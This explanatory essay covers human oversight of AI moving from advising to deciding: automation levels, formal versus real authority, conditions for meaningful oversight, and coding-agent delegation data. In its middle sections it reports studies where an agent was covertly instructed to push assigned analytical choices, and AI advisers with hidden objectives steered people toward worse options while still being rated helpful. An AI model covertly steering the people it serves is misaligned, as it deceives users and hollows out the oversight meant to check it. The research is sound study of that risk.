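# Human oversight when AI systems move from advising to deciding

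## What separates advising from deciding, and what makes oversight meaningful?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the supervision of an AI system by people who can influence what it does. Examples include a radiologist checking a cancer finding from image-reading software and a programmer reading machine-written code before a company uses it. Governments and companies count on these people to catch the system's errors, notice unfair treatment and answer for the result. Johann Laux, who studies oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, said in one of the institute's podcasts that people tend to trust an AI system more when they learn that a human is involved, but that this trust is misplaced if the human cannot do the job.

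Many AI systems only made recommendations, which a person then followed or ignored. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as files, programs and web services, so it can carry out its own recommendations. The person who used to choose now approves the agent's actions, watches them or reviews them afterwards. How much this person, the overseer, can still change depends on how the oversight is set up.

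### One loan application, four arrangements

A bank receives an application for a €10,000 loan. Under a scoring arrangement, an AI system estimates the risk that the applicant will not repay, and a clerk reads the file and the score, then decides. Under an approval arrangement, the system proposes a decision, such as a refusal, and nothing happens until the clerk approves it. Under a veto arrangement, the system decides, and the decision letter goes out at the end of the day unless the clerk stops it. Under a totals arrangement, the system decides and sends the letter at once, and the clerk receives a monthly table of applications, refusals and defaults.

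A system advises if its output takes effect only when a person acts on it, and decides if its output takes effect unless a person stops it. Suppose the clerk is ill for a day and nobody steps in. Applications pile up under scoring or approval, but letters still go out as usual under a veto or monthly totals. The software may be identical, and a bank could move from approval to veto by changing one setting.

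A second set of terms describes the person's role. The clerk is "in the loop" when each decision needs the clerk's approval before it takes effect, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while the clerk watches and can intervene. A clerk who sees only monthly totals is "out of the loop" for individual applicants.

Engineers drew finer distinctions long before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. The levels below follow the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), illustrated here with a loan office instead of an undersea vehicle.

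| Level | What the computer does | In the loan office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The clerk works from the paper file |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Every loan the bank could offer appears on screen |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Three suitable loans appear |
| 4 | Suggests one option | One recommendation appears, and the clerk does the rest |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval arrangement |
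| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto arrangement |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The clerk gets a notice of each letter sent |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The clerk can look a case up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects the case for notice | The clerk hears of cases that the software flags |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The clerk has no role |

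An advising system becomes a deciding one at the step from level 5 to level 6. Two of the four loan arrangements fit the scale badly. The scoring system does much of the work without suggesting a decision. The arrangement with monthly totals falls somewhere between levels 7 and 8, because the clerk always receives a report but never one about a particular applicant.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed the first of these difficulties by separately rating the automation of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For a loan, gathering means collecting payslips and credit records, and analysing means using them to estimate risk. Choosing means deciding whether to lend, and carrying out means sending the letter and transferring the money. The scoring arrangement has high automation in the first two functions and little in the last two.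 Under approval, the system also does most of the choosing, but the clerk must still consent to its choice.

The separate ratings matter because a person can still make the final choice but lose much of their influence over it. If the software overlooked the applicant's second income, even a careful clerk will judge the application on incomplete information. The authors wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", as it has for the scoring clerk, who now interprets a number.

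Neither scheme accounts for the stakes, so a wrong refusal of €10,000 and a wrong transfer of €10 million can fall at the same level. The more recent *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, from the research organisation GovAI, includes stakes by proposing to score an agent on two attributes, its impact and the oversight over it. The scoring relies on inspecting the code that runs the agent, which avoids the cost and risk of having the agent perform test tasks.

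### Formal and real authority

Under the approval arrangement, the clerk signs every decision but may not be the one who makes it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), an economics paper on firms, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In one of its examples, shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects of the divisions below them.

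Their explanation turns on information. In the model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn what the available projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. A superior who has the information picks her own favourite project. A superior who lacks it accepts the subordinate's proposal, since she can expect some benefit from it, whereas a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. Her expected payoff is

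*U* = *E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

Here *B* is the value to her of her favourite project, and *g*(*E*) is what she gives up to get informed. The term *α*, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of *B* she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and it measures how closely their interests align. The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*.

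The clerk corresponds to the superior and the AI system to the subordinate. If the clerk has time to study one file in ten, *E* is 0.1. If the system always has a proposal ready, *e* is 1. The system then has real authority over 90% of the loans, although the clerk has formal authority over all of them. Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload, urgent decisions and several superiors sharing the right to intervene. All of these can arise in an office that processes machine proposals in bulk.

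Two qualifications follow from the same model. First, the approval rate alone cannot show whether a clerk is reviewing proposals. An informed superior may well want exactly what the subordinate proposes, so a clerk who approves 98% of proposals may have studied every one and agreed, or may have read none. The second qualification favours delegation. Rubber-stamping is the best available policy for a superior without information, and Aghion and Tirole argue that well-run organisations always operate with some degree of overload, because closer control takes time and discourages initiative. Overruling software does not discourage it, so the point about initiative applies poorly here, but the point about time applies well. If the system's choices nearly always match what the bank would want (an *α* close to 1), paying a clerk to read every file may cost more than the errors would. But somebody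 has to check a good number of decisions to find out how close *α* is to 1.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, takes a similar view of signatures. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls it a flawed assumption that a decision is not automated as long as a human supervises it. It points out that the software has already completed a series of intermediate steps, such as selecting the relevant data, before the person sees its recommendation. A person who accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it adds nothing to those steps. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this situation and recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations treat the system as if it were operating autonomously.

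### Conditions for meaningful oversight

Oversight is meaningful when the overseer has the information, skill, time, authority and motive to change a wrong decision, and does so often enough to matter. This definition has two parts, one about the overseer's position and one about results. The EDPS emphasizes results. It considers oversight meaningful when active human involvement improves the quality of decisions, rather than being a formality or a symbolic gesture. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) gives the most systematic account of the overseer's position. It treats "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and takes reducing risk to be the main purpose of oversight. It defines an overseer as effective if and only if four conditions hold.

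The first is causal power, which means the overseer must be able to make a difference to the system or its effects. Watching is not enough, and neither are "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's input by default. The EDPS gives an example from 2020, when the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

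Epistemic access, the second condition, means knowing enough about the situation. Overseers need a rough understanding of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they can intervene and what each intervention would lead to. They may also need knowledge that has little to do with computers. For example, a person who does not know how seasonal workers earn their living will struggle to see that a system has misjudged one.

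The third condition is self-control, the ability to decide on any of the available actions and follow through. Exhaustion, drugs or the job itself can take it away. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles where so little happens that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. The weakness is then in how the job is designed, regardless of who does it.

The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer must want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. Overseers can fail this condition through ill will, but a conflict of roles is probably more common. A loan clerk with a monthly sales target, for example, has a reason not to overturn a doubtful approval. If the clerk must also write a report after every disagreement with the system but not after an agreement, some errors will go through because correcting them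 is tedious. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, says that designers cannot keep out people with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

The first three conditions are also, on this account, the conditions of moral responsibility, hence the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment that simulated the overseer's role, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal connection between themselves and a drone crash. These self-reports do not show that the participants knew less or performed worse, but they do suggest that an organisation that takes away an overseer's options may also weaken the overseer's sense of understanding.

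Organisations can still blame someone when the conditions for responsibility are missing. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the passengers, and a human in a badly designed system may similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology. A clerk who signs 300 proposals a day is vulnerable to this kind of blame.

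Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave some of their terms vague, especially "sufficient", because overseeing a factory robot requires different degrees of knowledge and power than overseeing a university admissions tool. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. But if "sufficient knowledge" means enough knowledge to reduce the risk, nobody can tell whether an overseer has it without checking whether the risk went down. The conditions are a good guide to where an oversight arrangement is likely to fail, but they cannot replace a count of the errors that people correct.

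### Tracking and tracing

A different account focuses more on the system and the people behind it than on the individual overseer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wrote *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* in response to the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners had endorsed "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it was. They argue that having a person in the loop is not sufficient for control. That person may be able to influence one part of a process but not a morally more important part, or may have so little information that the task amounts to pressing a button when a light goes on.

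They propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one human along the chain of design and operation. A name on an organisation chart does not satisfy the tracing condition. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study of physicians, quotes it as saying that the system's actions should be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" on the part of someone who designs or interacts with the system.

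Tracking differs from the ordinary idea of control, in which a controller causes each movement of the thing controlled. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that the better a system's behaviour changes along with the reasons and goals of its controllers, the more they control it, even if nobody touches a switch. A system can therefore be under human control even when it works too fast for anyone to follow. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that the usual answer to worries about autonomous weapons was to keep a person in or on the loop, and that this guarantees little when the system operates at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

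The two accounts can lead to different judgments of the same office, which matters for the argument over whether to keep a human in each decision. One bank might have a clerk with every power that Sterz and colleagues require, but a scoring system that doesn't take into account reasons the bank cares about, such as a temporary illness behind a missed payment. Another bank might have no clerk in the process, but a system that reliably applies the credit committee's reasons and a named officer who understands what the system does and where it fails. The second bank comes closer to satisfying tracking and tracing.

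### The four loan arrangements under these conditions

Scoring gives the clerk the strongest position. The clerk has full causal power, since no decision exists until the clerk makes one, and can apply the bank's reasons to each case. The weak point is the clerk's knowledge, because a bare score of 31 out of 100 does not show which facts produced it. Without knowing those facts, the clerk will find it hard to judge when to set the score aside.

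The approval arrangement formally preserves the same causal power, but reviewing 300 proposals in seven and a half hours leaves only 90 seconds for each. The reviewer loses epistemic access first, and real authority passes to the system along with it. Tracing also suffers, because a signature after 90 seconds is poor evidence that anyone understood the case.

A clerk with a veto has causal power only if there is enough time to use it. Sterz and colleagues give the extreme example of an override that is available only for a split second, which gives the clerk no power at all. Even a full day may not be enough if the clerk has to find a few bad decisions among hundreds of good ones. A distracted clerk whose approval is required delays a loan, but a distracted clerk with a veto lets a wrong refusal through. The veto role therefore requires closer attention, even though it does less to keep the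 clerk engaged.

The totals arrangement fails the first condition for individual applicants, because the clerk can only observe what happens to them. It may still allow meaningful oversight of the system. Sterz and colleagues count adjusting a system's parameters as a form of oversight, along with intervening during operation and reversing faulty decisions. If the table shows that refusals in one district have doubled, and the clerk has the authority to suspend the system, the clerk can prevent many wrong decisions at once. A colleague who reads files one by one might never notice the pattern. Applicants whom the system has already wrongly refused get no help unless someone reopens their cases.

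### Three quantities to measure

An overseer's effect on individual errors depends on the share of decisions they see, the share of errors they catch in those decisions, and their power to reverse a decision in time, which can be expressed as the share of caught errors they undo before the harm is done. If the decisions they see are a fair sample of all decisions, the share of errors corrected is the product of these three shares.

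An invented example shows how the share of decisions reviewed, the share of errors caught and the ability to reverse them interact. A bank's system makes 500 wrong decisions a year. When a clerk must approve every decision, the clerk rushes and catches only 20% of the errors, but can reverse all of those, which corrects 100. If the bank instead gives the clerk a veto and a random tenth of the decisions to study carefully, the clerk catches 80% of the errors in that tenth and reverses 90% of those in time, which corrects only 36. If the bank can select the most doubtful tenth instead, and that tenth contains 60% of the errors, the same careful clerk corrects 216. A clerk who reviews fewer decisions can therefore correct more errors, provided the selection is good. A full account would also count the correct decisions that the clerk overturns by mistake.

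Organisations can usually read the first quantity from their own records. The second is much harder to obtain because the approval log doesn't show errors that nobody caught. Measuring it takes a test with known answers or a later check against what happened. Laux drew the same contrast in the podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute. A company can give its overseer two sheets of instructions about bias and error and tick a box, but to learn whether the instructions work, it would have to test the overseer afterwards. Laux acknowledged that such tests are slow and costly, and that checklists are easier to apply at scale.

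The third quantity varies with the kind of decision and the direction of the error. A bank can reverse a mistaken refusal with a second letter, and if it arrives within a day, the applicant may have lost nothing. After a month, the house the applicant wanted to buy may have gone to someone else. A mistaken approval is harder to undo once the money has left the account.

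## Who decides when an AI only recommends?

A clerk who receives only a recommendation from an AI system keeps formal authority over the loan decision. Testing whether the clerk also has real authority requires knowing what the clerk would have done if the system had recommended the opposite. Researchers can study this in an experiment that randomizes which option the system recommends. A bank's own records are not enough, because each application comes with only one recommendation.

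Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, ran such an experiment with 50 professional analysts. The three researchers did the work at Anthropic, which makes the agent the analysts used, or through its fellowship programme. The analysts all practised causal inference, the use of data to estimate the effect of a measure. They had passed a test on the subject, according to a Chinese news report (新智元, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制*, 2026), and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

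### A farming cooperative and five coin flips

Each analyst worked for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. Greenfields subsidises an advisory service for its members, and about 40% of them have joined. The board wants to know whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. It will extend the service if productivity rises by about 3% to 4%, but it has never defined productivity.

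The analysts received data on the farms and had to submit an estimate of the service's effect, an uncertainty range and a recommendation. They spent about an hour on the task using Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. To reach the estimate, they had to make four choices. Turner (2026) lists these choices and the options for each in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
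|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences, which compares how much farms changed after joining with how much other farms changed | Levels adjustment, which compares the two groups directly and corrects for other differences between them |
| Farms the estimate covers | Only farms that joined | The full membership |
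| Weight of each farm | All farms count equally | Farms that produce more count for more |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, yet the options can lead to opposite advice. Suppose the service raises harvests by 5% and operating costs by 4% (invented figures). Yield per hectare then rises by 5%, which is enough for the board, but yield per unit of cost rises by only about 1%, which is too little. 新智元 reports that each choice could move the estimate in the actual trial by several percentage points.

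For each analyst, separate coin flips determined which option the agent would favour in each of the four choices and in the final recommendation. The researchers gave the agent hidden instructions to argue for its assigned options. According to a German account of the trial, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), they also told it to stay honest, never falsify data and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned side. If the agent had no influence on them, they would end up on that side half the time.

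### How much the agent's side mattered

On the four analytical choices, the analysts went with the agent's side 86% of the time. Some of them would have picked that option anyway, so the agent's influence was smaller than 86%. Let *f* be the share of choices that the agent's side settled. If the analysts settled the rest by themselves, they matched the agent on half of those by chance, which gives

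*f* + (1 − *f*)/2 = 0.86, so *f* = 0.72

This assumes that nobody picked an option just because the agent opposed it. The result agrees with the trial's main estimate that an option was 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The coin toss therefore determined the outcome of about seven choices in ten.

When analysts had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, they did not always defer, but they switched in 60% of cases, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed with them. On 77% of the choices, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

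The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller. The agent's side shifted it by an estimated 17 percentage points (*p* = 0.069). If the agent had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about seven times in a hundred, and researchers usually want fewer than five. Herdağdelen and colleagues also estimated that the agent made analysts 23 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but this result was even less certain (*p* = 0.110).

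The analysts may therefore have controlled the last step, but the earlier steps had already strongly influenced the answer. From the coin flips on the four analytical choices alone, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%, but it fits the task, in which the four choices affect the estimate and the board's threshold turns the estimate into a recommendation. An analyst could reason soundly from the estimate and still give the recommendation that the coin flips had made more likely.

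### What the analysts believed about their own decisions

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their choices correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Analysts who left the agent out of their justifications may still have remembered its part, because people defending a method usually give reasons for it without saying who suggested it. But later readers will find it hard to tell from such a justification whether its author ever weighed the alternative. The analysts' confidence would not show this either, since those who followed the agent every time were as sure of their recommendations as the others.

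People show the same pattern without AI. KIberblick compares it to anchoring, the pull of the first number or proposal offered, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. An article in The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents manipulated listing prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the prices swayed their judgments as much as those of undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on their own judgment of the house and the neighbourhood.

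Professional experience did not clearly help in the Greenfields trial either. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, none of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably predicted who would resist the agent. But the trial had only 50 analysts, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### The benefits of working with the agent

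The same trial also gives a reason to follow the agent. Another eleven analysts did the task without it. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses (about six of eleven) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent (about three of fifty). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

This comparison does not appear to have been randomized. According to 新智元, the eleven chose to work without the agent. They may have differed from the others in skill, habits or effort, which could explain part of the gap. The gap in flaws is too wide to be due to luck alone, but these figures don't show how much of it the agent caused.

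If even half of the improvement is real, a cooperative that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would probably get worse analyses. A serious coding error can mislead the board as badly as a one-sided choice of measure, and no competent analyst would defend the error. The agent may have reduced the influence of human mistakes while increasing that of its own preferences.

### How far the trial generalises

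The trial probably exaggerates how hard an ordinary agent pushes, because its agent was told to argue for one side and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. But an agent with no assigned side is still not neutral. When the researchers ran one, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs, while flipping a coin for each choice would produce any given combination in about 3%. It is still unknown how often analysts would follow these milder preferences.

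The trial also used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had at most two years of analysis experience. A farm adviser with ten years' experience might well have started with a firm view on how to measure productivity.

Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register plans so that they cannot pick the most flattering analysis after seeing the data. A different analysis probably could not turn 86% into 50%, so the late registration matters more for the borderline results.

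The most important limit is that the four choices had no right answer, so analysts who followed the agent did not make a mistake. The trial shows that they deferred, but not whether they would have deferred to bad advice.

### Advice with a hidden aim

Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues tested the effect of bad AI advice in *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the design. The 233 participants considered everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options. One was the best under the scenario's constraints, and the other three were worse in recognisable ways, such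 as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription or a response that amounts to self-blame.

Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated the options again. One adviser was neutral. A second had a hidden objective that gave it 100 points if the user came to prefer a particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other inferior options and none for the best one. A third had the same objective plus a set of established influence tactics.

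The two advisers with a hidden objective multiplied the odds that participants would prefer the inferior option by roughly five to eight. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points for the financial decisions and 20 for the emotional ones. The influence tactics did not reliably add to the effect. Most participants still called these advisers helpful. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% did so, compared with 98% for the neutral adviser. In the emotional scenarios, the share who called one of the two helpful was within a percentage point of the neutral adviser's.

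A user's satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether the advice was good. Some participants did say, without prompting, that they suspected an ulterior motive. The scenarios were hypothetical, and people may take more care when they are spending their own money. The participants were also not professionals working in their own field, so it is hard to apply the result to a loan office or a hospital.

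A small study suggests that expertise can help when there is an error to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals think aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test, but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often accepted finishing less, broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output. That seems at odds with the Greenfields result, where expertise gave no reliable protection. This may be because scrutiny exposes an invalid solution, whereas a defensible choice passes it. KIberblick likewise argues that software teams who review only for errors will not find a one-sided choice, because nothing about the choice is wrong.

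### Delegation in everyday use

In August 2026, three groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, released research on roughly 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude. People delegated consequential tasks in more than half of these conversations, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). They were especially likely to do so when they wanted professional guidance on legal and financial questions.

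The same research partly supports the view that people remain in charge. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. Users generally adapted the answers instead of using them verbatim, and often corrected Claude when it had misunderstood them. But an analyst at Greenfields could also have told the agent what to work on, corrected its misunderstandings and rewritten its text, while still leaving the choice of measure to the agent. The researchers also found that users varied in how much of Claude's output they understood. They worked with aggregated results, not the conversations, and those results cannot show what a user would have decided after different advice.

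### Several approvals based on one model

Organisations often ask several people to approve an important decision, on the theory that one will notice what another missed. The theory depends on their judging independently. Suppose a bank sends a new lending rule to three managers, each of whom approves 90% of sound rules and 30% of unsound ones. If half of all proposed rules are sound, one approval raises the probability that this one is sound from 50% to 75%. Three independent approvals raise it to

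0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.3³) ≈ 96%

Now suppose the managers all put the rule to the same AI model, receive the same assessment and adopt it, so that they all approve or all refuse. If the model is as good a judge as one manager, three signatures justify 75% confidence, the same as one. The bank's records look the same as they would if the managers had judged independently.

Real managers would fall somewhere in between, since they may ask different questions or know things that the model does not. How near they are to the bad end depends on how uniform the model's answers are and how closely people follow them. Both were high in the Greenfields trial, at 91% and 86%, although the second figure comes from an agent told to persuade. In practice, a model's own preferences would also push all of its users the same way, a problem the trial did not show because its coin flips pushed different analysts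 in different directions. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of a "false consensus" if many teams rely on one model, including teams that review AI safety.

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) points to another way variety could disappear. It builds on a project in which many research teams examined whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. A reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau had found that the researchers' own beliefs about the question were a major reason the teams' estimates differed. When the instructions for two coding agents included an anti-immigration belief, the agents' estimates barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

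This should reassure anyone worried that an agent will produce whatever result its user hopes for, but it may be a problem for an organisation that deliberately puts people with opposing views on a committee. If each member relies on the same agent for the analysis, they may no longer examine the question in different ways.

Checking a model's work does not necessarily restore a reviewer's independence. *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) describes a workshop in which users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant checked that the sources behind an answer existed but not whether they were current, and the sources were out of date. Heil attributes this to the AI having already framed the answer, so people verified it within that frame. He adds that Nicolai Foss raises almost the same question in an essay on keeping a human in the loop. Even three reviewers can confirm each other's work and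 miss the same problem if they all check within the same frame.

### When deference is reasonable

Following advice is often the right thing to do. An analyst who lets the agent write code the analyst would probably have got wrong gives up nothing the board wanted from a human. The same is true when the analyst lets the agent choose between options that lead to the same recommendation. Advice is also supposed to change minds when it contains good arguments. The problem in the Greenfields trial is that the analysts would mostly have accepted the opposite conclusion if given arguments for it.

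When a person defers to an AI's recommendation, a check is lost if someone else was relying on that person to judge the point themselves. A bank that relies on its clerk to catch missing payslips loses little when the clerk accepts the software's view of how much weight a missed payment deserves. But if the clerk's signature is supposed to show that a human considered whether the applicant deserves an exception, it no longer shows that when the clerk accepts the software's view on that question. In a related ruling in 2023, the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

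An organisation can measure this kind of deference as the trial did, even when there is no correct answer. It can vary the recommendation at random in test cases and count how often the reviewer's decision changes with it. A reviewer whose decision always changes with the recommendation adds no judgment on that point, however careful the written reasons look.

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, says that scientists who leave a data analysis to an agent should know its methods, the files it opened and whether anyone could reproduce the results. An analyst could know all that and never have thought about the method the agent didn't choose. Turner sets a higher standard for his own work. Before he puts his name on an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under the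 alternatives. A Greenfields analyst who met that standard could have told the board that the answer depended on what the board meant by productivity, and the board could have chosen the definition itself.

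## How far has software development moved from AI advice to AI decisions?

The Greenfields analysts used Claude Code for about an hour on an invented case. Programmers use it and similar agents every day on software that other people depend on, and the companies that sell the agents log what happens. No other kind of work provides such detailed evidence about which decisions people have handed over to AI.

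### From finishing a line to submitting a change

Early code-completion tools, such as the first version of GitHub Copilot, and the chatbots that followed were advising systems. Suppose an online shop charged some customers twice for postage. A programmer fixing this with a code-completion tool would type the start of a line and see a suggested ending, then press a key to accept it or keep typing to reject it. The programmer would still have to find the faulty file, choose a remedy and run the tests. Chatbots later wrote much longer passages, but their code had no effect until someone copied it into the project.

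With an agent, the programmer can describe the fault and ask for a repair. The agent searches the project for the code that calculates postage, reads it and plans a fix. It edits a file, writes a test that reproduces the double charge, runs the test and revises its edit if the test fails. It can then submit a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the shared version of the software.

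By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action. If the user turns on auto-approve, the agent's actions take effect unless the user interrupts. A schedule or another program can also start an agent non-interactively, in which case nobody may be watching.

Auto-approve lets the agent decide some of the work, but not necessarily all of it. The agent decides which files to edit in the programmer's copy, but its pull request remains advice until the colleague accepts it. If the colleague's review is what protects the shop's customers, auto-approve removes little protection. It removes much more if the agent can run commands on the live order database, because those commands affect customers before any colleague sees them.

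### Why software yields such good measurements

A coding agent works by editing files and running commands, and the program that runs it can log each action. Version-control systems also record each change to a project, so a team can compare versions and restore an old one. Above all, programmers can test many results by running the code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, gives this as a reason people find it easier to trust a coding agent and catch its mistakes.

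The February study drew partly on data from Claude's API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agents' actions in that data, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

These advantages make it risky to generalise from software. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take a lot of effort, which Anthropic suggests could slow the growth of trust. But it could also speed it up, because a manager who has no easy way to find an agent's errors will see few of them and may conclude that the agent is reliable.

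Mistakes in software are also often easier to undo. Only 0.8% of the actions in the API sample appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But this percentage doesn't measure how serious the consequences are. If an agent edits files 200 times and then sends one mistaken email to every customer, only about 0.5% of its actions are irreversible, though the email may be the only one that matters.

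The evidence is weaker outside Anthropic's own product. The company can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end, but it sees its API customers' agents one action at a time and cannot reliably group those actions into sessions. It also cannot see whether a customer's employees check the results later.

### Who makes which decisions

The most direct evidence on who makes the decisions comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier read each session's transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It then attributed each decision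 to the user or to Claude.

In the postage example, the user might decide to repair the fault and to treat the job as finished when the tests pass, while Claude decides to leave past orders unchanged. Claude might then choose the file, the correction and the test, while the user specifies the command that runs the tests. The user has made two of three planning decisions and one of four execution decisions, so the session scores 67% for planning and 25% for execution.

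Across all sessions, people made an average of about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. The two percentages do not show who made most of the decisions overall, because that depends on how many there were of each kind. If a session had 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, a user with the average shares would make 7 planning decisions and 8 execution decisions, or 30% of the total.

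Claude also took more actions per instruction when it made more of the decisions. A typical session had about four turns, each consisting of an instruction from the user and the work Claude did in response. Claude took around ten actions per turn on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The average was about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

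Users who knew more about the task delegated more. The classifier rated each user's expertise in the specific task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a novice. An instruction from a novice typically led to about five actions, and one from an expert to about 12. A session counted as a verified success if the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise.

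This suggests that a person can hand over much of the execution and still direct the work well. But part of the link between expertise and success may come from how Anthropic measured them. The classifier inferred expertise from how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A session that went well for other reasons could make its user look more expert. Some of these signs of expertise are also signs of oversight, so the result may mean that checking Claude's work helps, whatever the user's background.

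### What the decision counts could miss

Counting decisions gives each one the same weight. In the postage example, Claude's choice to leave past orders alone leaves customers who already paid twice without a refund, which may matter more to the shop than everything the user decided. Execution decisions can also have large consequences, as when the agent picks a command that deletes records. The 70% figure therefore doesn't rule out that the agent makes the most important decision in many sessions.

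A transcript is also imperfect evidence of influence. If Claude proposes an approach and the user types "yes, do that", a classifier could reasonably attribute the decision to the user. The Greenfields analysts also made the final choice of their methods, although the agent largely determined what they chose. Other decisions may not be recognizable as decisions in the transcript. If Claude rounds postage up to the next euro and neither side mentions it, the classifier has to identify from the code that an alternative existed.

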